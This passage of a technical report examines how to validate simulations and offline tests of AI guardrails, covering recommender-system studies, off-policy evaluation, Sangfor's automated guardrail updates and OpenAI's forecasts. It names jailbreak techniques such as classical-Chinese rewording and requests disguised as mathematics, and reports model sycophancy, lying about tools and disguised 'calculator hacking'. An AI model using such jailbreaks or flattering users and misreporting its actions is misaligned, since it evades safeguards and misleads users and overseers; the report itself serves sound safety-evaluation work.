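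Maksai and colleagues also tried to predict live click-through rates from several offline measures together, including accuracy, the variety of the recommendations, and how often the recommendations were both useful and unexpected. They fitted a formula to one period of live results and used it to predict the next. On swissinfo.ch, the formula's typical error was less than half the error from assuming a constant click-through rate. But the best formula differed between sites and algorithms, and they found none that worked everywhere.

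They also tried the replay method that Li and colleagues had tested at Yahoo!. With about 200 stories to choose from, replay kept only 266 of 55,587 events. The replayed click-through rate for the first story in each list followed the live rate fairly well, but the rate for the third story did not, because clicks on it depended on the two stories above.

In *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms*, Rossetti, Stella and Zanker (2016) report that the offline ranking of algorithms clearly contradicted the online one. They used the same people for both tests, so differences between users cannot explain the contradiction. The study recruited 100 users to judge film recommendations, so it is less direct evidence about a commercial service. Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, describe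 the 2016 study's results more mildly, as similar rankings with some exceptions.

Peska and Vojtas compared offline and live results at a Czech travel agency. They scored 800 versions of three recommendation methods offline on 18 measures, then tested 12 of the versions live for a month. Among people who had viewed only one or two tours, the versions that best predicted past choices tended to get more clicks. Among people who had viewed 16 or more, the correlation was negative. The researchers suggest that experienced visitors already know the obvious tours and want something new.

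Two of the 12 versions predicted past choices almost equally well, but in the live test they had the lowest and highest click-through rates (0.56% and 1.12% among people who had viewed up to five tours). In the offline data, about 4% of recommendations from the version with the lowest rate were tours the person had already viewed, compared with 20% for the one with the highest. The researchers suspect that the less successful version recommended too few familiar tours. An offline measure of novelty had distinguished the two versions, but the researchers needed a live test to find out which one users preferred.

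Peska and Vojtas then fitted a formula that explained 42% of the variation in click-through rates on data not used to fit it. The offline measures may account for only part of this, because the formula also used the number of tours a person had viewed, and click-through rates fell as that number rose. In a second live test, the versions chosen using the formula had a click-through rate of 0.69%, compared with 0.64% for the best earlier version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

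### Larger live tests

Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026), in *ZoRRO*, compared systems that performed more similarly. They tested a simple method, also called ZoRRO, against a neural network and a list of the most popular stories at the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet.

| System | Offline score (guessing gives 50) | Live click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| ZoRRO | 63.8 | 4.19% |
| Neural network | 62.5 | 4.33% |
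| Most popular stories | 59.7 | 2.96% |

The offline test correctly ranked the popular list last but reversed the order of the top two. Kruse and colleagues think one reason may be where the recommendations appeared. Their offline data came mostly from the front page, where ZoRRO's preference for recent stories may be an advantage, while the live recommendations appeared further down the page.

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) looked for offline measures that would predict sales at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, and tested each of five settings on a fifth of users for two weeks. Offline, they measured recall@20 and "order density", the share of correctly predicted clicks that led to an order.

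| Offline measure | Live result | Change in live result for a 1% rise in the measure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click-through rate | +0.90% | 0.87% to 0.93% |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37% to −0.04% |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33% to 2.19% |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56% to 0.97% |

Better recall brought more clicks, and although a smaller share of them led to orders, the shop sold more overall. The evidence is narrow despite the 26.5 million impressions, because all five settings belong to one model and lie along one trade-off. Recall rose as order density fell, so the study can't fully separate their effects. It also doesn't show that a different model with the same recall would sell as much.

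At Netflix, offline estimates of what a recommendation adds agreed closely with live results. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) estimates how much engagement the service would lose without a given row of titles on its home page. In 11 A/B tests, the company removed rows and measured the actual loss. The offline estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses. Measuring the added effect avoids the problem seen with popular stories at swissinfo.ch, where recommendations got credit for views that would have happened anyway.

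| Study | Tested live | Amount of live data | Agreement with offline results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcin and colleagues, with follow-up by Maksai and colleagues | Three algorithms in the follow-up data | About 168,000 clicks | Best strategy offline was worst live |
| Peska and Vojtas | 12 versions | 4,287 users, 928 clicks | Positive for new visitors, negative for the most experienced |
| Kasalický and colleagues | Five versions on each of five services | 6,300 to 68,800 users per version | Best live version chosen 12.9% to 34.3% of the time |
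| Kruse and colleagues | Three systems | 3.5 million impressions | Top two reversed, third place correct |
| Wilm and Normann | Five settings of one model | 26.5 million impressions | Different measures predicted clicks, orders and sales |
| *Beyond Raw Engagement* | Removal of home-page rows | 11 A/B tests | R² of 0.82 |

### A comparison inside a simulation

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tests eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. The "online" results are also simulated, so they show how offline scores relate to performance with artificial users, not real ones. In one environment, 1,000 simulated users rate 1,700 items. Recommending a topic makes a user like it more, but recommending it too often in a short time bores the user and lowers their ratings. Each recommender trained on 100,000 initial ratings,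 then made recommendations and retrained on the responses until it had 200,000 ratings.

Krauth and colleagues found that offline scores correlated with users' average ratings in all six environments, but beyond a certain point, improvements in the offline score brought smaller and smaller gains in ratings. The correlations are probably higher than developers should expect in practice. The researchers drew the initial ratings uniformly at random, which removed exposure bias. Their eleven recommenders also included one that made random predictions and one that had access to the true ratings, and such extremes make a high correlation easier to obtain.

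The ranking of recommenders depended on how much data they started with. Bayes MF was among the best with 100,000 initial ratings, but with only 1,000 it ended up behind SGD MF, a related method. The comparison with 1,000 ratings used a single run, so the result may be partly due to chance. LLORMA had a fairly low offline score but did well from the first simulated recommendations. The offline test had trained it on only 80,000 ratings, keeping the rest for scoring, and its score rose considerably when it trained on all 100,000.

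The researchers could also choose whether recommendations changed users' tastes in the simulation. A recommender that chose the items with the highest average ratings scored about the same as random guessing offline. In the simulation, it did much better than guessing when tastes could change, because it made certain topics more popular, but not when tastes were fixed. Krauth and colleagues regard failure in such a simulation as strong evidence against a recommender, but warn that success does not show it will work in the real world.

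### What applies to guardrails

A company needs live comparisons to find out which offline measures predict its guardrail's performance. Macro-F1 might predict the number of complaints at one company, while false refusals on a few common tasks might predict it better at another. The guardrails compared should differ in design as well as strictness, because a measure that works across one system's settings, as at OTTO, may not work for another system. The company should also repeat the comparison as its users gain experience, because the travel agency's results reversed between new and experienced visitors.

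Guardrail benchmarks can have a form of popularity bias, in which a guardrail gets credit for catching requests that the AI model would have refused anyway. Suppose guardrail A catches 90 of 100 harmful requests, but the model alone would have refused 85 of those 90. Guardrail B catches only 60 of the same 100, and the model would have refused 45 of them. A scores higher, but it prevents 5 harmful responses while B prevents 15.

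A simulation can rank systems correctly while misestimating how well each one performs, as the ChatGPT forecasts by Williams and colleagues showed. This can happen even when R² is high. If a simulation predicts that three guardrails will miss 1%, 2% and 3% of attacks, and they actually miss 10%, 20% and 30%, the ranking is correct and R² is 1.

Some problems with offline tests of recommenders should be smaller for guardrails. Exposure bias matters less because a guardrail benchmark has an answer key. Offline and live tests of a guardrail can also measure the same thing, wrong decisions, whereas offline recommender tests often measure how well a system predicts past choices and use that to forecast clicks or sales.

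But live tests of guardrails are much harder because serious failures are rare. The table shows roughly how many cases each of two groups would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. The guardrail figures assume 5 false allows and 2,000 false refusals per 100,000 cases, as in the earlier example of rare harm.

| Outcome | Starting rate | Cases needed per group |
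|---|---|---|
| Click on a recommendation | 4% | 36,000 |
| False refusal | 2% | 73,000 |
| False allow | 0.005% | 30 million |

Even if a guardrail halved the number of false allows, a live test would need about 940,000 cases per group to detect the change. Software records clicks automatically, but someone has to recognise each false allow, and each one may do harm. A company could therefore use a live test to check a simulation's predictions about false refusals long before it had enough data to check its predictions about false allows.

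The live recommendation tests also provide little evidence about attackers, who look for a guardrail's weaknesses. A reader who ignores a poor recommendation has no reason to search for a worse one.

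## Off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning

An agent's guardrail often makes several decisions within one task, and each can change what the agent does next. If the guardrail refuses an email with a file attached, the agent may ask for approval or try to upload the file elsewhere. A log shows only what followed the old guardrail's decisions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, have studied this problem for decades as off-policy evaluation. Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule (a policy) would perform, using data collected under another.

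At each step, the policy observes a state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward r. An episode consists of H steps, and the policy's value is its expected total reward per episode. For a guardrail, an episode could be one task, the state could be everything the agent has done so far, and harm or delay could count as a negative reward. Replay of news recommendations is the special case of a single step, because one visitor's click has no effect on the next visitor.

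### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to the recorded episodes that the new policy would produce more often. Let π₀ be the logging policy and π₁ the new one. In the notation of Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, the ratio for step t is

ρₜ = π₁(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

The weight of an episode is the product of its ratios, and the estimate is the average over all recorded episodes of

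ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

An episode's probability depends on the policy's choices and on how the environment responds to them. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio. The estimate is therefore correct on average if the log records the right probabilities and π₀ had some chance of choosing every action π₁ might choose, a condition called overlap.

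The method needs a lot of data when episodes are long. Suppose the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new policy is deterministic. A recorded episode of H steps then counts only if it matches the new policy at every step, which happens with probability 1 in 2^H.

| Steps per episode | Share of episodes that match | Expected matches in a million episodes |
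|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 1 |
| 50 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 0.000000001 |

With 50 steps, a log of a million episodes almost certainly contains no match, so the estimate is zero whatever the policy's true value. A match would have a weight of about 10¹⁵ and make the estimate far too large. The method is still correct on average, but no company will ever have enough logs for these errors to average out.

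Long episodes are less of a problem when the two policies are similar. Suppose the logging policy makes its usual choice 99% of the time. A new policy that always makes that choice matches about 61% of 50-step episodes. If the new policy makes a different choice at two of the 50 steps, it matches about 1 in 16,000.

Two changes to importance sampling reduce its variance. The step-wise version multiplies each reward by only the probability ratios up to that step, since later decisions can't affect it. Weighted importance sampling divides by the average weight, which introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows. Neither change makes up for action sequences that the new policy would choose but the log lacks.

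### Models and doubly robust estimates

Another approach is to learn a model of the environment from the log, then run the new policy in that model. Fitted Q evaluation works without a model. It learns Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. Both methods can learn from episodes that only partly match the new policy, so their estimates vary less from one log to another.

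The accuracy of model-based estimates depends on how well the model generalises to situations that are rare or absent in the log. For example, a model trained on few refused uploads might predict that the agent will give up when it would try another website. Jiang and Li warn that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses importance sampling to correct it. Let Q̂ be the model's estimate of Q, and V̂(s) the average of Q̂ over the actions that the new policy might choose in state s. Working backwards from the end of the episode, where D is zero, the estimate at step t is

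Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. For one step, suppose that 20% of refusals would be mistakes, that the logging policy refused 10% of cases at random, and that the new policy refuses them all. The table shows what each method would estimate from a very large log.

| Model predicts | Log gives the chance of refusal as | Importance sampling | Model alone | Doubly robust |
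|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (wrong) | 10% (right) | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 20% (right) | 20% (wrong) | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 10% | 30% | 25% |

The doubly robust estimate is correct if either the model or the recorded probability is correct, but not if both are wrong. The data used for the correction must also be separate from the data used to fit the model.

The formula still multiplies ratios over the episode, so the problem with long episodes remains. Jiang and Li show that a good model removes only the variance that comes from the logging policy's random choices. If rewards or the environment's responses are also random, the variance can be large even when the model's Q is perfect. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) avoids the long product by comparing how often each policy visits a state, but the evaluator then has to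 estimate these visit rates as well.

### Evaluating a policy that learns

Off-policy evaluation methods estimate the value of a fixed policy, but an adaptive guardrail changes as it learns. Training the guardrail on 70% of a log and testing it on the rest isn't enough, because in live use its own decisions would have produced different training data. *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2016) presents three evaluators that feed a log to a learner step by step, as replay does, but also handle settings where each action affects the next state.

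The queue evaluator extends their earlier queue method by keeping a separate queue for each combination of state and action. After each choice, it reveals the next reward in that queue and moves the learner to the recorded next state. Per-state rejection sampling sorts the log by state only. It goes through the records for the current state and accepts each with probability

π₁(a | s) / (M × π₀(a | s))

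where π₁ is the learner's current policy and M is the largest value of π₁/π₀ for any action in that state. Per-episode rejection sampling applies the same test to whole episodes. The learner updates as it goes through an episode, and if the evaluator rejects the episode, it restores the learner to its earlier condition.

| Evaluator | Needs the logging probabilities? | Needs a known set of states? | When it stops |
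|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | No | Yes | The chosen action has no outcomes left in the current state |
| Per-state rejection sampling | Yes | Yes | The current state has no records left |
| Per-episode rejection sampling | Yes | No | The log has no episodes left |

For the first two evaluators, the state must also contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. The basic guarantee of all three is that, given what the learner has experienced so far, what the evaluator supplies next has the same distribution as in live use.

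The guarantee doesn't make the average score unbiased, because some runs stop earlier than others. Suppose the logging policy chose action B 99% of the time, while the learner chooses A and B equally often. Runs that choose A will usually run out of data first, so the later scores will come mostly from runs that chose B. If B leads to higher rewards, those scores will be too high. A version of the per-episode method that keeps M fixed removes this bias, but it usually accepted hardly any episodes in the tests.

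Mandel and colleagues tested the evaluators on logs from 11,550 players of Treefrog Treasure, a game that teaches children fractions. The learner chose how to change the difficulty of the exercises, and its reward depended on whether players improved and kept playing. With four decisions per player and a learner that made some random choices, the per-episode method supplied an average of 261 episodes before stopping, and the per-state method supplied 174. The learner got experience equivalent to only about 2% of the logged players. The test measured how long the evaluators could run and didn't compare their scores with live results.

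In a simulated problem with known answers, per-state rejection sampling was much more accurate than a model learned from the same log. The model greatly overestimated how quickly the learner would improve. Rejection sampling stopped producing estimates when its data ran out, while the model continued to produce poor ones.

Another simulation, with 20-step episodes, shows the value of knowing the learner's action probabilities. The logging policy and the tested policy both chose actions at random. The per-episode method accepted none of 10,000 episodes when it had only the tested policy's chosen actions, and all of them when it had that policy's probabilities.

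Guardrails for agents would be difficult to test with any of the three methods. Two tasks rarely have exactly the same history, so the queue and per-state methods would soon run out of data unless the evaluator grouped similar states. If states in the same group differed in a relevant way, such as whether a client had given consent, the guarantee would no longer hold. The per-episode method needs no groups, but it would reject almost every long task unless the new guardrail behaved much like the old one.

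### How reliable the estimators are

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, where they could measure each policy's true value by running it. No method was consistently best. The most successful method, which combines a doubly robust estimate with fitted Q evaluation, came within 10% of the best result in only 30.0% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q evaluation alone.

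Differences between the policies reduced accuracy more than long episodes did. From a baseline of short episodes and similar policies, lengthening the episodes made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. In Enduro, a racing game with episodes of 1,000 steps, none of the methods based on models or value estimates clearly beat an average of the logged rewards, which does not depend on the new policy.

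*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether estimators could rank policies for simulated robots and similar tasks. The correlation between estimated and true rankings was 0.69 in one group of tasks, where the logs covered a wide range of situations and the policies had learned from those same logs. It was 0.25 in the other group, where some logs were narrower and the policies had learned elsewhere. A company comparing a new guardrail with an old one is probably closer to the second situation.

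The type of error matters as well as its size. On some tasks, fitted Q evaluation greatly overestimated poor policies, which could lead a company to release an unsafe guardrail. When a learned model failed, it tended to give all policies similar values, which is less dangerous but doesn't help in choosing between them.

Choosing the right estimator is difficult because a log doesn't contain the true long-run values to check it against. One test measures, on new data, how far each Q̂ is from the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state, but a less accurate candidate can have a smaller error on this test. Suppose state A leads with equal probability to B, which always gives a reward of 1, or C, which always gives 0. The correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and their squared errors add up to 0.25 per episode because the state that follows A is random. A candidate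 with values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 has a total of only 0.125, although its values for B and C are wrong.

*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) proposes a different test, which checks whether a candidate's one-step errors are related to the differences between its values and those of each rival. If a rival is close to the truth, the difference between its values and the candidate's is close to the candidate's error, so a strong relationship suggests that the candidate is inaccurate. On Hopper, a simulated robot, the method was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method. Its guarantees compare the chosen candidate with the best one available, so they give little assurance of accuracy if all the candidates are poor.

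### When the environment changes

Averaging estimates from old and new episodes also assumes that the environment stays the same. If a guardrail's estimated false refusal rate over five months is 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, the average is 4%, but if the trend continues, next month's rate will be 7%. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) therefore estimates the new policy's performance for each past episode and uses a standard forecasting method to predict its performance in the next one.

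They tested this on a simulated car whose acceleration declined with wear and on marketing data from three large companies' websites.

| Data | Typical error, average of all past estimates | Typical error, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 68.2 | 17.2 |
| Website with strong drift | 0.0068 | 0.0033 |
| Website with mild drift | 0.00029 | 0.00025 |

On the third website, where little changed, the two methods performed about equally well. The websites' true values were unknown, so the researchers compared each prediction with the next estimate from the log. They didn't compare forecasting with averaging only recent episodes, which might have achieved much of the improvement. The method has no theoretical guarantee, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that accurate prediction may be impossible if the environment changes arbitrarily.

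A forecast can also mislead if the logging policy caused the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that can walk or run to complete its daily task. Running earns more on any given day but wears out the motors, which makes both walking and running less effective later. If the robot mostly ran during logging, the log will show walking getting worse, even though a robot that only walked would not have worn out its motors. Similarly, a strict guardrail might drive employees away from an agent, and a forecast from the log collected under it could wrongly predict that they would keep leaving under a more lenient one.

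Their method, OPEN, corrects for the logging policy twice. One correction estimates how the new policy would have performed in each period, and the other estimates how that period would have changed the next if the new policy had been in use. OPEN then learns how performance in one period predicts performance in the next, and extends the pattern into the future. It relies on three main assumptions:

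- The way in which performance changes stays fixed, and past performance is enough to predict it.
- The logging policy had a reasonable chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.
- Estimates from consecutive periods are correlated, which lets OPEN filter out some of their noise.

The first assumption fails if damage builds up invisibly, as when a motor works normally until it breaks. It would also fail if an attacker probed a guardrail for weeks before finding a way through, because the guardrail's record would look stable until the attack succeeded. The second assumption is also harder to meet than usual, because the method multiplies the weights from two consecutive periods. If one recorded period in 1,024 matches the new policy, only about one pair in a million will match it.

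In four simulated environments, OPEN often predicted future performance better than methods that ignored change or assumed it had an outside cause, but its errors could be large when change was fast. It gives a single number with no confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues say that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible.

### What a safeguard's log can answer

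A company that wants to use these methods should record the probability of each decision, along with all the information available to the guardrail at the time. Fu and colleagues note that logging probabilities is often impossible when a system mixes machine learning with hard-coded business rules. Human approvals cause a further problem if they depend on facts missing from the log. For example, supervisors might approve emails only to firms they have checked by phone. Allowing such emails would look safe in the log, but a guardrail that can't make phone calls might allow harmful ones too.

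Recording probabilities is not enough if they are all 0 or 1. VEPA's rules involve no randomness, so a log of their decisions has no overlap with a new guardrail wherever the two disagree. The company can create some overlap by randomising harmless choices, such as whether to ask for confirmation before a routine internal email. It should randomise only a few steps in each task, because the weights multiply across steps. If the current guardrail asks 10% of the time at one step, a new guardrail that always asks has weights of at most 10. With five such steps, the weights can reach 100,000.

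One check on overlap is the effective number of episodes, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each episode. If 990 episodes have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 50, the effective number is only about 39. A high number doesn't prove good overlap, because the log omits situations that the old guardrail always prevented. Voloshin and colleagues warn that evaluators often can't verify overlap in practice. The company should therefore also list the kinds of decision that the new guardrail would make and the old one never made.

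Randomising is usually unacceptable when one option is to allow a harmful action. A leaked medical record can't be recalled, and the patient never agreed to take part in an experiment. Attackers could also exploit the randomness by trying repeatedly. If a guardrail allowed a random 1% of harmful requests, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Extra refusals are easier to test than extra approvals. Refusing a random sample of harmless requests causes only some delay, and shows how agents and employees respond. No acceptable experiment shows what would happen if the guardrail allowed the actions it now always refuses as dangerous.

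Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 tasks and is considering a more lenient guardrail. In 920 tasks, the new guardrail would have made the same decisions as the old one throughout, and five of these tasks ended in harm. In the other 80, it would have allowed something that the old one always refused. The log doesn't show how those 80 tasks would have continued, so the new guardrail's harm rate across all 1,000 tasks could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8.5%. A larger log of the same kind would not narrow this range. A model could produce a single figure, but that figure would depend on assumptions about what happens after the new guardrail allows the action.

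## Checking a simulation against live deployment

Once a guardrail is in use, a company can check a simulation's predictions against live results. Such checks are rarely published. Sangfor and Uber have reported results from adaptive guardrails in production, but did not compare those results with a simulation's forecast. OpenAI has compared forecasts with live results, but for language models, not guardrails.

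### Sangfor's guardrail in production

Sangfor put a small guardrail model into production on 30 March 2026 and has since updated it mainly through an automated system called SESG. Between April and June, 15 new kinds of threat required an update. Ming and colleagues report that SESG handled 14 of them, and they describe six in detail. SESG failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

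Discovering a new jailbreak technique or a harmful topic missing from the guardrail's training can trigger an update. Sangfor's security staff collect new techniques, such as rewriting a harmful request in classical Chinese, from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and online forums. Customers report most of the missing topics, such as help with gambling, but software also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is unusually far from the training data.

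In both cases, staff confirm the threat and supply a description and at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. SESG keeps every example that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, adds some easier ones, and trains a new version of the guardrail on all the examples it has kept so far. What happens next depends on the new version's F1 scores, given here in percent.

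| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Write new training examples |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no drop of more than 5 points on any earlier one | Release |
| Anything else | Train further on the remaining errors, then test again |

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. These times exclude how long a threat was active before anyone noticed it. The release rule compares each version only with the previous one, so a score could fall by 5 points in every round and still pass. This did not happen in the six rounds. The score for classical Chinese, for example, was 96.7 after its own update and 96.2 at the end.

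The human check makes it hard for an attacker to corrupt the training data with false reports. It also makes Sangfor's results weak evidence about guardrails such as LiSA, which can change their rules after a few unchecked reports.

### What Sangfor's tests leave out

The test sets for the six threats consist of harmful cases the guardrail let through, harmless ones it wrongly flagged, and some harmless cases that staff wrote. They show whether an update fixed a known problem, but not how much harm the guardrail misses overall.

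Suppose live traffic contains 1,000 harmful messages. The guardrail catches 600, and staff discover 100 of the 400 that it missed. An update that fixes those 100 gets a perfect score on them, whether it also catches all of the other 300 or none. The updated guardrail's miss rate could be from 0% to 30%. To narrow this range, Sangfor would have to check a random sample of the messages that its guardrail allowed.

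Ming and colleagues also tested the final version on three sets of published attacks, where it had F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These sets contain no harmless cases, so the guardrail could not lose points for false refusals. In such a set, precision is always 100%, and

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

with F1 written as a fraction. The guardrail therefore missed about 11%, 6% and 14% of the attacks, roughly twice as many as a reader might infer from the scores.

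### AdaptiveGuard on new threats

Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when its detector flags an input as unusual, on the same six threats.

| Threat | Sangfor's original guardrail (F1) | After SESG's update for the threat | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
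| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged none of the false claims about territory or the dangerous safety advice, so the guardrail never learned about either threat. It flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples of the other four threats. Ming and colleagues still trained AdaptiveGuard on all the examples of those four, so its scores on them are probably higher than if it had trained only on the examples it flagged.

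In their own tests of AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues used ten published jailbreak methods and found that the detector caught 95.5% of unfamiliar attacks, with an F1 of 96.1%. The detector could still miss false claims about territory, because many of those methods give a request a strange form, such as a cipher or a block of code, while a false claim about territory reads like any other sentence.

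Ming and colleagues built a competing system, so their rerun is not a neutral test. They also chose threats that had got past Sangfor's guardrail and used examples in Chinese and English. AdaptiveGuard had learned what is normal from a different set of prompts, and its detector might do better after training on Sangfor's ordinary traffic.

Even so, the rerun exposes a gap in the original simulation, which used only prompts that the detector had already caught, so missed detections could not lower the result. In live use, a guardrail has to detect a threat before it can learn from it. A guardrail that detects four out of six threats and learns those four perfectly still has no defence against the other two.

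A benchmark can also overstate a guardrail's live error rates. On its benchmark, Uber's *Persona Guardrail* wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and wrongly allowed 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked, but the reported live rates are below 1% and below 2%, respectively. The benchmark deliberately includes difficult cases, such as a valid request for one agent sent to another. It also covers different agents from those in production, so the comparison doesn't show how well a more representative test would have predicted the live rates.

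### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Although the update changed a language model rather than a guardrail, it shows how user feedback can distort both a system's training and its tests.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions. It completed the release on 25 April, saw by 27 April that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

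The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is uncertain. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

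The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings. If people rate a model higher when it agrees with them, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change will look like an improvement in a test that uses them.

A guardrail that learns from complaints could have the same problem. If people report half of all false refusals but only 2% of false allows, as in the earlier example, a guardrail that makes 100 errors of each kind receives 52 complaints. If it becomes more lenient and makes 20 false refusals and 400 false allows, it receives 18. Complaints fall by 65%, while errors more than double, from 200 to 420. A company therefore needs at least one measure of errors that doesn't depend on the reports its guardrail learns from.

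### Forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations is the closest published example of a simulation that researchers checked against later live results. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the production results, which came from the two weeks starting a week after release.

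The table gives five of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's live rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
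| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across several models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, and this much simpler method did about as well. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, and its average score was no better. It was more useful for misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for eight of the 11.

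To find the source of the errors, the researchers then had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment, so that the conversations matched those in production. Any remaining difference in the rates had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

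Freezing the forecasts in advance did not prevent every mistake. After seeing the results, the researchers found that they had recorded the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The mistake made the "no change" assumption look worse and their own method look better. They corrected it and published the results with and without the correction. A company should therefore freeze the input data and the scoring program along with the forecast.

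Old public data can replace private logs to some extent. Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and obtained rough but useful forecasts for recent models. However, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six misbehaviours most relevant to agents than for the rest, so testing an agent's guardrail on ordinary chat data may give unreliable results.

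OpenAI still uses the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. But these studies forecast one reply or one stretch of work by a model that doesn't learn from reports. An adaptive guardrail is harder to forecast, because an early error in the simulated reports can alter every later version of the guardrail.

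### A validation procedure

A company could combine these methods to check a simulation of its own guardrail. Each step tests a different part of the simulation.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the report generator to one live period | Which errors people report, and how late | Reporting rates for errors too rare to appear in an audit |
| Fix a forecast for the next period | A simulation that only fits the past | The cause of a wrong forecast, without further runs |
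| Run the guardrail in shadow mode | Wrong decisions on current traffic, and slow or failed responses | Users' and attackers' reactions |
| Release in stages beside a frozen version | Reactions, and the effect of learning | Rare harms, or reactions that take longer than the test |
| Audit unreported decisions at random | Errors that nobody reported | Failures much rarer than one in the number of cases audited |

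### Fitting and fixing the forecast

To fit the report generator, the company needs to know which decisions were wrong and which of those were reported. Suppose its guardrail makes 100,000 decisions in April, and reviewers check a random 5,000. They find 100 false refusals, 48 of which someone had reported. The reporting rate for false refusals is then about 48%, with a 95% range of roughly 38% to 58%. The company can use the same audit to measure how late the reports arrived and how often people complained about correct decisions. To estimate how often errors are correlated, it would need extra reports about the same incidents.

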